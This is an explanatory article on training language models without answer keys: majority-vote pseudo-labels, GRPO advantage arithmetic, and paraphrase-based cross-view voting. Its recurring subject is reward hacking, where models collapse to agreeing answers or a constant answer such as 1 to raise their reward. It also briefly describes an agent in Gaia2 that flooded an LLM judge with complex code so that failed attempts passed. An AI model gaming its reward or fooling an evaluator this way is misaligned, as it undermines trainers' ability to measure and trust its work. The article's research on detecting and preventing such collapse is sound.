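# Multi-view consistency training and reward hacking

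## Reinforcement learning without answer keys

Multi-view consistency training trains a language model on questions without supplied answers. The trainer asks the model each question in several wordings, such as the original and a paraphrase, that all have the same correct answer. Each wording is called a *view*, and the model's most common answer to one view becomes the training label for another. Researchers proposed the method in 2025 to fix a flaw in a simpler label-free technique, which takes the label from the most common answer to the same wording and can teach a model to give consistent answers rather than correct ones. Both techniques modify a standard training procedure that relies on an answer key.

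### Training with a key

In the standard procedure, the model receives a prompt, such as a competition mathematics problem, and generates a chain of reasoning followed by a final answer. A complete response sampled during training is called a *rollout*. A small program extracts the final answer, compares it with the answer key and returns a reward, typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make rewarded rollouts more probable. The program checks only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the right number through bad reasoning earns the full reward.

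*Tulu 3* (2024) gave this arrangement its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores responses with a reward model, a second network that learns to predict human preferences. RLVR puts a checking function in that network's place. It has been central to the recent gains of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 series, according to He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*

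A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, because on an easy question nearly every rollout earns it. The useful quantity is how much better a rollout did than the model usually does on that question. Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, estimates the usual result with a separate value network about as large as the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and scores each one against the others. The score is the *advantage*:

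advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes each token (word or word fragment) of that rollout more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the model.

GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from the start of the run. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and the training objective subtracts this divergence times a coefficient β. According to *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the purpose is to raise the reward while keeping the model's general capability. In practice β is small. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, used 0.04.

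### Why keys run short

RLVR needs questions with known answers that a program can check. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Golden Goose* that dataset builders typically discard mathematical proofs and medical diagnostic reasoning because no simple checker can grade them, and that human-written problems with checkable answers are expensive to collect. Even in code, the domain best suited to RLVR after mathematics, only 380,000 of about 1.66 million synthetic questions in one collection ended up with usable test cases. For cybersecurity, they found no open training data of this kind.

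Existing labelled questions also stop being useful as models improve. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sampled eight rollouts from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for each of roughly 78,000 mathematics problems. On about 88 per cent of the problems, all eight rollouts received the same score, mostly because the model solved the problem every time. *Golden Goose* reports the same effect in a much smaller model after long training, when only about a quarter of 136,000 examples still produced both successes and failures.

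Both papers present methods for generating new labelled problems and report that these problems restart progress. Label-free training is therefore one of several responses to the shortage. The case for it is strongest where no one can write an answer key. He and colleagues argue that reliable labels become infeasible as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, add that human evaluators may need a model's help to find errors once tasks approach expert difficulty. Questions without answers are plentiful, but as *DE-Venus* (2026) notes, they cannot directly supply a verifiable reward. Training on them therefore requires a substitute for the answer key.

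### The majority vote as a key

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for matching its own majority answer. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, with the answers withheld. For each question, the procedure samples 64 rollouts, extracts the final answers and picks the most frequent one. That answer becomes a *pseudo-label*, a model-produced answer that training treats as correct. Rollouts that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 rollouts, and the next round takes a new vote from the updated model. This is *single-view voting*, because the vote and the rewarded rollouts use the same prompt.

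The method assumes that a model's sampled answers agree more often when they are right. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On MATH-500, its learning curve was close to that of the same model trained on the true answers. Its score fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent, on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

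In a run with a smaller Qwen model, the average accuracy of single answers after training was more than 20 points higher than that of the original model's majority vote, even though voting was the only source of training labels. Zuo and colleagues attribute this partly to the repeated voting, since a better model produces better labels for the next round.

Their other explanation is that a wrong pseudo-label can still produce correct rewards, because a rollout that ends in a different wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". Early in the AIME run, the vote picked the right answer for only 37 per cent of questions, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. This depends on the model's wrong answers being scattered. The untrained model's most frequent answer made up just 16.6 per cent of its predictions, so most of its mistakes differed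 from the wrong label. Training on votes pushes answers to cluster, and when a model's errors cluster on one answer, they match the wrong label and are rewarded.

The method also needs a model that already knows something about the questions. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each level separately, the gain fell from 45 points on the easiest level to 17 on the hardest. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is no formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable, which makes it harder to design these methods on principle.

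### One question, eight rollouts

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, but five of the model's eight rollouts end in 12 and three end in 15. The vote makes 12 the pseudo-label, so five rollouts get a reward of 1 and three get 0. The mean reward is 0.625, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. A rollout that ends in 12 has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) ÷ 0.484, or about +0.77. A rollout that ends in 15 has an advantage of (0 − 0.625) ÷ 0.484, or about −1.29.

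| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Advantage from the vote | Reward from a true key | Advantage from a true key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 15 (right) | 3 | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | +1.29 |

The vote reverses all eight rewards, so training pushes the model toward the wrong answer. The Lucky Hit does not help because every wrong rollout matches the wrong label. The harm comes from the five mistaken rollouts agreeing with each other. If they had ended in five different numbers, the three 15s would have won the vote and training would have pushed the model toward the right answer.

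After the update, 12 is somewhat more probable, so it is more likely to win the next vote, and by a wider margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same cycle, in which a popular but false answer is rewarded and its share of the vote grows each round. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all rollouts score alike. If the next group splits seven to one, the seven 12s get about +0.38 each and the lone 15 gets about −2.65, roughly twice the penalty that each correct rollout received before.

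When all eight rollouts give the same answer, the advantages are zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group with uniform rewards contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, "however many of those rollouts were wrong". The model now answers 12 every time, and the reward on this question can no longer change that. Only the KL penalty or the side effects of training on other questions could still shift the answer.

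The KL penalty helps little. He and colleagues work out where training would settle if the pseudo-label stayed fixed and the objective were the reward minus β times the divergence. At that optimum, every response that matches the label has its starting probability multiplied by e^(1/β), and all the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. If 12 starts with a probability of 62.5 per cent, it ends at about 82 per cent with β = 1 and above 99.99 per cent with β = 0.1. A heavier penalty slows the drift toward 12, but it would slow a drift toward 15 just as much, because the formula contains no information about which answer is true. The penalty only keeps the model close to the starting model, which already favoured 12.

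### Hacking a vote and hacking a test

*Reward hacking* means raising the training reward while the correctness it stands for stays the same or falls. *Collapse* is the sharp fall in true accuracy that follows when reward hacking dominates a training run. Both can also occur without voting, and the better-known cases involve a faulty grader.

In programming tasks the grader is usually a suite of tests. If the suite passes a patch that does not fix the bug, training rewards the wrong behaviour. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) set out to measure this problem. In *Gaia2* (2026), an AI agent learned during training to put strings of increasingly complex code into its outputs, which overwhelmed the language model acting as judge and led it to pass failed attempts. An extra check on style stopped the exploit. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) classes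 such loopholes as defects in the verifier's implementation and recommends searching for them before training begins. Repair can be hard even when there is a known correct patch to check new tests against. In the audit of coding tasks, 61.9 per cent of the repair tests that language models wrote failed on that patch.

The weakness of a majority-vote reward is that it uses agreement as a substitute for truth, and better code cannot fix this. In the eight-rollout example, the comparison program worked correctly, since the five rewarded rollouts matched the most common answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), which developed the same kind of reward concurrently with TTRL, points out that a model can earn the maximum reward by giving an identical response to every prompt. Some of the paper's own training runs ended close to that point.

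The TTRL paper claimed that taking the reward from the model itself "mitigates reward hacking". This is true of hacks that target an external grader, because a vote among the model's own answers involves no judge or test suite to exploit. But the paper overlooks an easier hack, in which the model raises its reward by making its answers agree.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to using a single view of each question, and propose taking the label from the majority answer to a reworded version. A wrong answer that is popular because of one phrasing should then lose its reward, since it would also have to win the vote on the other phrasing.

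Both votes, however, come from the same model, which may make the same mistake in both wordings or learn to give one answer to everything. He et al. group paraphrase voting with other rewards that a model generates from its own outputs. They compared five such rewards, including single-view voting, and all five raised accuracy at first and later lowered it. They did not test paraphrase voting, so their comparison doesn't show whether a second wording prevents reward hacking or only delays it.

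## How majority voting on one prompt is hacked

Single-view voting can fail in two ways. The model may become certain of whatever it already answered most often to each question, even when that answer is wrong. It may also give a *constant answer*, the same final answer whatever the prompt contains. A theorem proved by He and colleagues is about the growing certainty and does not predict a constant answer, which is how the worst collapses in experiments end.

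### How a majority becomes a certainty

*Sharpening* is training that concentrates probability on answers the model already preferred. He and colleagues derive it by following one question through repeated votes. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. Suppose that a training step runs to completion, so that the model reaches the best trade-off between the reward from the vote and the KL penalty with coefficient β. The probability then becomes

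p* = p · e^(1/β) ÷ (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The effect is easier to follow in odds, meaning the probability of the majority answer divided by the probability of all other answers combined:

p* ÷ (1 − p*) = e^(1/β) · p ÷ (1 − p)

Each completed step multiplies the odds by e^(1/β), which is greater than 1 for every positive β. In the earlier example, where β = 1, one completed step raised the probability of the wrong answer, 12, from 62.5 to 82 per cent. A second step raises it to 92 per cent, and a third to 97 per cent.

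These gains accumulate because the derivation measures the KL penalty from the current model at each step. GRPO normally measures it from a frozen copy of the starting model, which would hold 12 at 82 per cent however long training continued. With realistic settings, this ceiling is too high to matter. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the odds could still grow by a factor of e^25, or about 70 billion. He and colleagues used no KL penalty in their default runs.

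In practice, each update moves p only part of the way to p*. According to the theorem, p still converges to 1 if the same answer wins every vote and each update makes effective progress. As p approaches 1, each update removes at least a fixed percentage of the probability remaining on other answers. The theorem gives the rate as e^(−1/β), but the proof supports that rate only for updates that reach p*. It supports a slower rate for partial updates.

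Sharpening therefore helps on questions where the most common answer is right and does harm elsewhere.

He and colleagues checked the prediction on four MATH-500 problems. They trained a model on each problem separately for 50 steps, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The table gives the probability of the majority answer.

| MATH-500 problem | Step 1 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
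| Level 3, no. 146 | 12.7% | 48.9% | 91.1% | 99.8% |
| Level 1, no. 187 | 6.6% | 26.4% | 79.9% | 99.0% |
| Level 1, no. 262 | 15.1% | 51.4% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| Level 3, no. 122 | 11.3% | 43.6% | 84.3% | 98.5% |

The majority answer stayed the same on all four problems. On problem 187, only one rollout in fifteen gave that answer at the start of training, but almost all of them gave it by the end.

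### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem assumes a stable majority, which is plausible when the vote uses 1,024 rollouts. If a model splits its answers 55 to 45 between two candidates, the less likely answer would win fewer than one in a thousand such votes. But the main training runs used eight rollouts, and at that size the less likely answer wins outright about 26 per cent of the time and ties another 26 per cent. Early updates on a closely divided question can therefore push in different directions, and the model may converge on either answer.

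The theorem also assumes effective learning, which its statement defines as a rise in p at every step. This condition is too weak, because a probability that rose from 60 to 65 per cent, then to 67.5, with each gain half the previous one, would never pass 70. The proof uses the stronger condition that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the remaining distance to p*. For small votes, this condition becomes doubtful close to consensus. When p reaches 99.8 per cent, about 98 per cent of eight-rollout groups are unanimous and produce no update from the reward, so progress slows, though the reward does not reverse it.

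A more serious limitation is that the theorem treats each question in isolation. A model uses the same parameters for all questions, so an update on one can change its answers to others. If the theorem held separately for every training question, accuracy would reach 100 per cent on questions where the starting model's majority answer was correct and zero on the rest. Overall accuracy on the training questions would then equal that of the starting model's majority vote. In experiments, it has ended up both above and below that level.

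Some runs ended well above the starting model's majority vote. He et al. compared that vote, taken over 1,024 rollouts, with the average accuracy of single answers after single-view training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the initial vote scored 50.8 per cent and the trained model averaged 68.1 per cent. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3 and 48.9 per cent. They give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but Zuo et al. had reported only 40.2 per cent for the same 7B model on that benchmark after the same kind of training. The comparison is therefore better evidence that training can exceed the initial vote than of how large the gain is.

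Two experiments on single problems help explain this. In both, He and colleagues used the average log-probability of the response's tokens as the reward, instead of a majority vote. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether it was right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

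They then trained on each of six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and tested the model on two other problems. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right. These were favourable tests, because direct training had already corrected the model's answers to the same two problems in the earlier experiment. Even so, the result shows that reinforcing a wrong answer to one question can improve the answer to another. Such side effects can also be harmful, and in longer runs on large datasets the harm eventually outweighs the benefit.

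### Five rewards that rise and then fall

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, which contains about 17,000 competition mathematics problems. Each GRPO step used 64 problems with eight rollouts per problem. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 answers per question. They also tracked the share of rewards that matched the rewards a true answer key would give.

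At first, training with single-view voting matched or beat training on the true answers on all three competitions. Later it led to reward hacking, as the reward from the vote kept rising while competition accuracy and the accuracy of the rewards both fell.

The other four rewards measured the model's confidence in its own output. The paper lists cross-view voting as a related method but does not include it among the five.

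| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Matching the most common final answer | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Probability | A high product of all token probabilities | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetitive text |
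| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

Rewarding a response's probability fails because every extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1, so the model can raise its reward by writing less. Averaging over tokens fails because the model can raise the average by repeating a predictable phrase. Majority voting uses only the final answer, so neither trick works on it, and it did not collapse within the first pass through the data.

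He and colleagues argue that all these rewards lead to sharpening. Their Proposition 1 covers rewards that rise with the model's own confidence in a response. When an update makes a favoured response more probable, that response keeps or increases its advantage in the next round. Their proof sketch assumes that each update raises the probability of the better-rewarded of two responses relative to the other. The proposition does not cover self-certainty, because an improbable response can also have very uneven next-token probabilities.

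They next tried to prevent the collapse by tuning. For majority voting they varied four settings:

- **Sampling temperature.** Lower temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8, which make rollouts less varied, produced unstable labels. A temperature of 1.2 delayed the decline but lowered the peak, and 1.0 gave the best balance.
- **Mini-batch size.** With all 64 problems in a single update, training was most stable. With one problem per update, later updates relied on votes from an outdated version of the model, and the run collapsed within 20 steps.
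- **KL penalty.** A coefficient of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training less steady.
- **Number of rollouts.** Runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220. Runs with eight or fewer lasted the full pass.

He and colleagues attribute the last result to a stronger majority signal. A larger vote estimates the model's preferred answer more reliably, but this is useful only while that answer is correct. The more reliable estimate also brings training closer to the stable majority that the theorem requires.

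Combining the most stable settings extended the run to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data, before it collapsed. He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that tuning changes only its timing. This is convincing for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on this dataset, but some of their own results do not fit the general claim. Self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved much at any of the rollout counts they tried. In a majority-voting run with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, more than 80 per cent of the individual rewards stayed correct throughout. Small training sets are another exception.

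The starting model affected when training collapsed far more than the KL penalty did. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a supervised fine-tuned version improved before collapsing. Larger models were no more stable. Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than the 1.7B version, and an 8B Llama derivative collapsed about 40 steps before its 3B counterpart.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on earlier training. Of the Qwen and Llama models it compared, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved under majority voting without later collapsing. It did so on both mathematics and science questions. Llama-3.2-3B could also improve under majority voting, but only after supervised training on complete reasoning traces. Training on the same problems with the reasoning removed did not help. Self-certainty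 caused collapse in every setting tested, so its apparent stability in the other study does not carry over to different models and data.

### One answer to every question

Shafayat and colleagues give the clearest description of a collapsed model. They call their form of single-view voting Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 DAPO problems, with 16 problems per step and 32 rollouts per problem. They used RLOO instead of GRPO, which means they compared each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

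Accuracy on three held-out competitions at first rose about as fast as in a run with true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about twice the starting model's accuracy and 75 per cent of what the run with true answers eventually reached. Accuracy then fell sharply, while the reward from the vote and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped at the same point.

After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with a few incoherent tokens and the final answer 1. One prompt asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The correct answer is 8, but the model responded with the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

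Sharpening question by question would not produce this. In the theorem's limit, the model keeps its initial majority answer to each question. It also keeps its original reasoning for that answer, because training multiplies the probability of every response that reaches it by the same factor. The SRT model kept neither its initial majority answers nor its original reasoning. Since the reward checked only the final answer, the text before it could become nearly random without lowering the reward.

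The same method ended much closer to the theorem's prediction when Shafayat and colleagues trained on a small test set, the 30 questions of AIME 2024, without their answers. The model settled on a single response to nearly every question, yet its accuracy remained high. They suggest that its answers came to agree on all 30 questions before it could learn a general shortcut, and that the reward then stopped producing useful updates.

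Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, distinguished these outcomes by counting the distinct final answers in each training batch. A batch contains many questions, so it should still contain many distinct answers if the model settles on an answer to each question separately. In their runs, the count fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed, and the model eventually gave the same answer to every question, within and across batches.

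Published scores can hide such a collapse. Ye and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best validation score for methods that failed late in training. Their results table shows majority voting raising the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 46.9 to 59.6 per cent, but the collapse that can follow appears only in the training curves.

Giving the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward, but so would consistently giving correct answers, or repeating a different mistake for each question. Shafayat and colleagues argue that training arrives at the single answer when it is easier to learn than the mathematics. That answer also works immediately on new questions, whereas learning to agree on an answer to one problem may not help with the next.

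The timing supports this explanation. At 16 problems per step, the SRT run had used at most 9,600 of its 17,398 problems by step 600, so it would not yet have repeated a question if it went through the dataset in order. Nor would the runs by He and colleagues that collapsed within 220 steps, since they used 64 of about 17,000 problems per step. The theorem describes repeated votes on the same question, which therefore cannot explain these collapses. The updates must have changed the model's answers to questions it had not yet trained on.

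GRPO makes this possible because it applies a rollout's advantage to every token, including those of the final answer. Ye and colleagues argue that the model can therefore raise its reward by making frequent answers more probable, without improving its reasoning. A small number such as 1 probably wins the vote on many competition problems, so training repeatedly makes it more probable, which will rarely happen with a number such as 4,046. One proposed remedy is to mask the answer tokens during the update.

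A calculation shows how a common answer could then spread. Suppose a model ignores the question and answers 1 in a fraction q of its rollouts, and otherwise answers as before. If its previous most common answer had a share s, then 1 overtakes it once q exceeds s ÷ (1 + s). If s was 60 per cent, q must exceed 37.5 per cent. If s was 16.6 per cent, the average for the untrained model in the TTRL paper's AIME run, q only has to exceed about 14 per cent.

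The constant answer would therefore win first on hard questions, where the model's answers are scattered. Each win makes the answer 1 more probable on other questions, until it also wins on those the model used to answer correctly. This would explain the sudden jump in reward. Shafayat and colleagues also found that collapse came sooner on DAPO than on 12,000 easier problems from the MATH dataset, where it took more than two passes, which fits this explanation. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO.

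Training can also collapse when the model sees the same questions repeatedly. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems with majority voting. The model improved for a time, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged toward a single output. With 64 problems per step, it had seen each problem about 30 times by then.

To help isolate the cause, they replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answers and kept these labels fixed during training. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the labels wrong. Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

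A model that answers 1 to every question earns a reward from fixed labels only on questions labelled 1, whereas a majority vote changes every label to match the model's answer. The constant answer is therefore more likely to be caused by labels changing than by labels being wrong. But training on fixed labels can also fail. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues labelled 1,024 problems by a single vote and then made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three competitions fell to zero. Because the updates relied on increasingly outdated rollouts, the test does not show how fixed labels behave in ordinary training.

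### Why a collapsed model stays collapsed

Under RLOO, as under GRPO, every rollout in a unanimous group has zero advantage. The model could move away from a wrong answer only if some rollouts disagreed, and disagreement becomes rare. If the right answer to a question still has a probability of 1 per cent and the popular wrong answer has 99 per cent, about 92 per cent of eight-rollout groups will be unanimously wrong and provide no training signal.

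In almost all the remaining groups, the correct rollout is outvoted. It receives a reward of 0 and a large negative advantage, so the update makes the correct answer even rarer. The correct answer would need five of the eight rollouts to win an outright majority, which would happen in about five of every billion groups.

Once the model has collapsed to a constant answer, this is true of nearly every question. Shafayat and colleagues included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 in the reward, and their model still collapsed.

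Even a true answer key would do little at this stage. If all eight rollouts end in 1, they all get the same reward whether 1 is right or wrong, so the model again learns nothing. Further training could help only if the model started producing different answers again, so it is more practical to return to a checkpoint from before the collapse.

Choosing that checkpoint from the reward alone is difficult, because the reward also rises during genuine improvement. The number of distinct answers per batch is more informative and needs no answer key. But in the runs that Ye and colleagues describe, this number fell at the same time as accuracy, so it may give little advance warning.

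## Labelling each wording by the vote on the other

*Cross-view voting* rewards rollouts on one view of a question for matching the most common answer to another view, so a popular answer no longer directly reinforces itself. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues introduced the method in *Co-Reward* in August 2025, then retitled the paper *Co-rewarding* and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. In the new version, they call the method Co-rewarding-I to distinguish it from two variants that take labels from a teacher model.

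The idea comes from self-supervised learning. In image recognition, for example, a network may learn to represent two altered copies of one picture similarly, such as a cropped version and a recoloured one. Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle to final answers. Many of the image methods also train the network to represent different pictures differently. Co-rewarding-I has no equivalent term, so its reward does not favour different answers to different questions.

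### From sixteen rollouts to one update

Before training starts, a separate language model rewrites every question once. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The trainer draws a batch of questions, each in its original wording and its paraphrase.
2. The model generates eight rollouts for the original and eight for the paraphrase.
3. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one in each group of eight.
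4. The program swaps the two winners. The vote on the paraphrase becomes the pseudo-label for the original, and the vote on the original becomes the pseudo-label for the paraphrase.
5. Each rollout gets a reward of 1 if it matches its new label and 0 otherwise. GRPO computes the advantages separately within each group.
6. The trainer updates the model on both groups.

Let v be the most common answer among the original's rollouts y₁ to y₈, and v′ the most common answer among the paraphrase's rollouts y′₁ to y′₈. Let r(a, y) equal 1 if rollout y ends in answer a, and 0 if it does not. The advantages are

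A_i = (r(v′, y_i) − mean of r(v′, y) over the original's group) ÷ standard deviation of the same rewards

A′_i = (r(v, y′_i) − mean of r(v, y′) over the paraphrase's group) ÷ standard deviation of the same rewards

The training objective is the sum of two GRPO objectives, one for each wording, with the usual clipping and KL penalty. If each wording were labelled by its own vote, the method would reduce to single-view voting on two separate prompts. The same model answers both wordings, so both terms update the same parameters.

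Sampling takes the most computation. Zhang and colleagues use 128 problems per update. If each problem comes in both wordings, eight rollouts per view make 2,048 responses, compared with 1,024 for single-view voting on the originals alone. Computing the update also means processing twice as many responses. Their runs on the MATH dataset last 170 to 220 steps, which comes to roughly 350,000 to 450,000 responses. The 7,500 rewrites only have to be generated once, and the finished model answers each question in a single wording, so using it takes no more computation than before.

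With the same compute, a trainer could sample sixteen rollouts of the original wording. This would measure the model's preference on that wording more precisely but would not show whether the preference depends on the wording. Alternatively, the trainer could keep the total at eight by sampling four rollouts per wording, which makes the votes less reliable. If a model gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, the right answer wins an outright majority in 89 per cent of eight-rollout votes but only 74 per cent of four-rollout votes.

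### One view gains and the other loses

In the earlier example, the correct answer was 15, but five of the eight rollouts ended in 12. Suppose the paraphrase is easier for the model, so that six of its rollouts end in 15 and two in 12.

The vote on the paraphrase gives 15, which becomes the label for the original. The three correct rollouts on the original now get an advantage of about +1.29 and the five wrong ones about −0.77, as they would with a true answer key.

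However, the vote on the original gives 12, which becomes the label for the paraphrase. Only two of the eight rollouts match it, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The two wrong rollouts get an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and the six correct ones get about −0.58. The swap therefore corrects the training on the original but reinforces wrong answers on the paraphrase, where the model was mostly right.

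For any given pair of votes, swapping changes which view gets which label but not how many labels are correct. Suppose single-view voting correctly labels 60 per cent of the original questions and 70 per cent of the paraphrases. Swapping reverses these figures, so the average stays at 65 per cent. Any benefit from the swap must therefore come from its effect on later votes.

The first version of the paper reports a combined "voting accuracy", which counts a question as correctly labelled if either vote is right. This can hide wrong rewards, since the example counts as a success even though eight of its sixteen rewards are wrong. The same graph also shows the accuracy of each view's votes separately, which is more informative.

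Later votes can improve because each wording trains toward the other's answer until one of the votes changes and the two agree. A simplified model with only two possible answers, separate parameters for each view and no KL penalty can estimate which vote changes first. In that model, a GRPO update moves the log-odds of 15 (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of 12) in proportion to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The push is therefore 0.484 upward on the original and 0.433 downward on the paraphrase.

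The original is also closer to changing its majority answer. Its log-odds need to rise by 0.51 for 15 to take the lead, whereas the paraphrase's would have to fall by 1.10 for 15 to lose it. The vote on the original therefore changes first. Both votes then give 15, and both views train toward the right answer. Under single-view voting, the model would instead have become increasingly sure of 12 on the original and of 15 on the paraphrase.

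This works only because the correct answer had the larger majority. If seven rollouts on the original had ended in 12 and only five on the paraphrase in 15, swapping would have led both views to 12. Swapping tends to settle a disagreement in favour of the more one-sided vote, whether or not its answer is correct. Actual training is less orderly than this model because eight-rollout votes are noisy and the two pushes partly cancel when they act on the same parameters.

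Swapping labels has no effect on a view whose rollouts all agree, since their advantages are zero whatever the label. If all eight rollouts on the original end in 12, the paraphrase still receives that label, and its two wrong rollouts again get +1.73. The original no longer provides a learning signal, but its vote still reinforces the wrong answer on the paraphrase. If one rollout on the original still differed, the swap would matter, because a single 15 among seven 12s gets +2.65 under swapping but −2.65 under single-view voting.

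### Other ways to count the same votes

A simpler way to use two wordings is to add the paraphrases to the dataset as extra questions and label each prompt by its own vote. Zhang and colleagues compared this with swapping the labels, which separates the effect of the swap from the effect of having twice as many questions. Another simpler way is to pool all sixteen rollouts in a single vote and label both wordings with the winning answer. The table applies each rule to the example.

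| Labelling rule | Label for the original | Advantage of 12 | Advantage of 15 | Label for the paraphrase | Advantage of 12 | Advantage of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote within each view | 12 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 15 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Swapped votes | 15 | −0.77 | +1.29 | 12 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Pooled vote | 15 | −0.77 | +1.29 | 15 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Sum of both votes | 12 and 15 | 0 | 0 | 12 and 15 | 0 | 0 |

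Pooling does best here, since 15 wins by nine votes to seven and all sixteen rewards are correct. But when the pooled vote is wrong, both wordings are mislabelled. If 12 had come up seven times on the original and three times on the paraphrase, it would have won the pooled vote by ten to six. Swapping would still have labelled the original correctly, at least for that update.

Pooling also counts each view's rollouts in the vote that sets that view's label. If one phrasing leads eight rollouts to the same mistake, they make up half of the pooled vote, and training rewards them if their answer wins. Under swapping, a rollout never affects the label used to score it in the same step.

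The last row of the table comes from a discrepancy between two papers. In their survey of label-free rewards, He and colleagues write the Co-Reward formula as a sum, with one point for matching the vote on the original and another for matching the vote on the paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues define the method so that only the vote on the other wording counts.

The two formulas are equivalent when the votes agree. A matching rollout then gets 2 points instead of 1, but the standard deviation also doubles, so the advantages are the same. When the votes disagree, the formulas lead to different training. In the example, every rollout matches exactly one of the two winners and gets 1 point, so all the advantages are zero and the question has no effect on the reward part of the update. A rollout ending in a third answer would get 0 points, so training would push the model away from that answer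 without favoring 12 or 15.

The summed reward would therefore make the method more cautious, because it would learn little from questions on which the two wordings disagree. Co-rewarding-I trains on those questions, and if either vote was correct, one wording gets the right label and the other gets a wrong one. Anyone who implemented the survey's formula would be testing a different algorithm.

### Writing the paraphrases

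All these rules except voting within each view depend on the two wordings having the same correct answer. In their ICLR presentation slides, Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that rephrasing a question leaves its mathematical essence unchanged.

They used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model several times larger than any they trained, to write the paraphrases. They prompted it to rewrite each question with "different wording and a different real-world scenario" while keeping the mathematical logic and the final answer. It also had to avoid copying phrases or sentence structures and make the new question natural, clear and solvable. The method therefore relies here on a more capable outside model, although it needs no answer key and the rewriter does not have to solve the problem or supply an answer.

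The rewrites can differ considerably from the originals. One original problem is to solve 1/2 + 1/x = 5/6 for x. The paraphrase describes two pipes that together fill five-sixths of a tank in an hour, with the first filling half of the tank and the second filling 1/x of it. The answer to both is 3, but the paraphrase also requires the model to turn a story into an equation.

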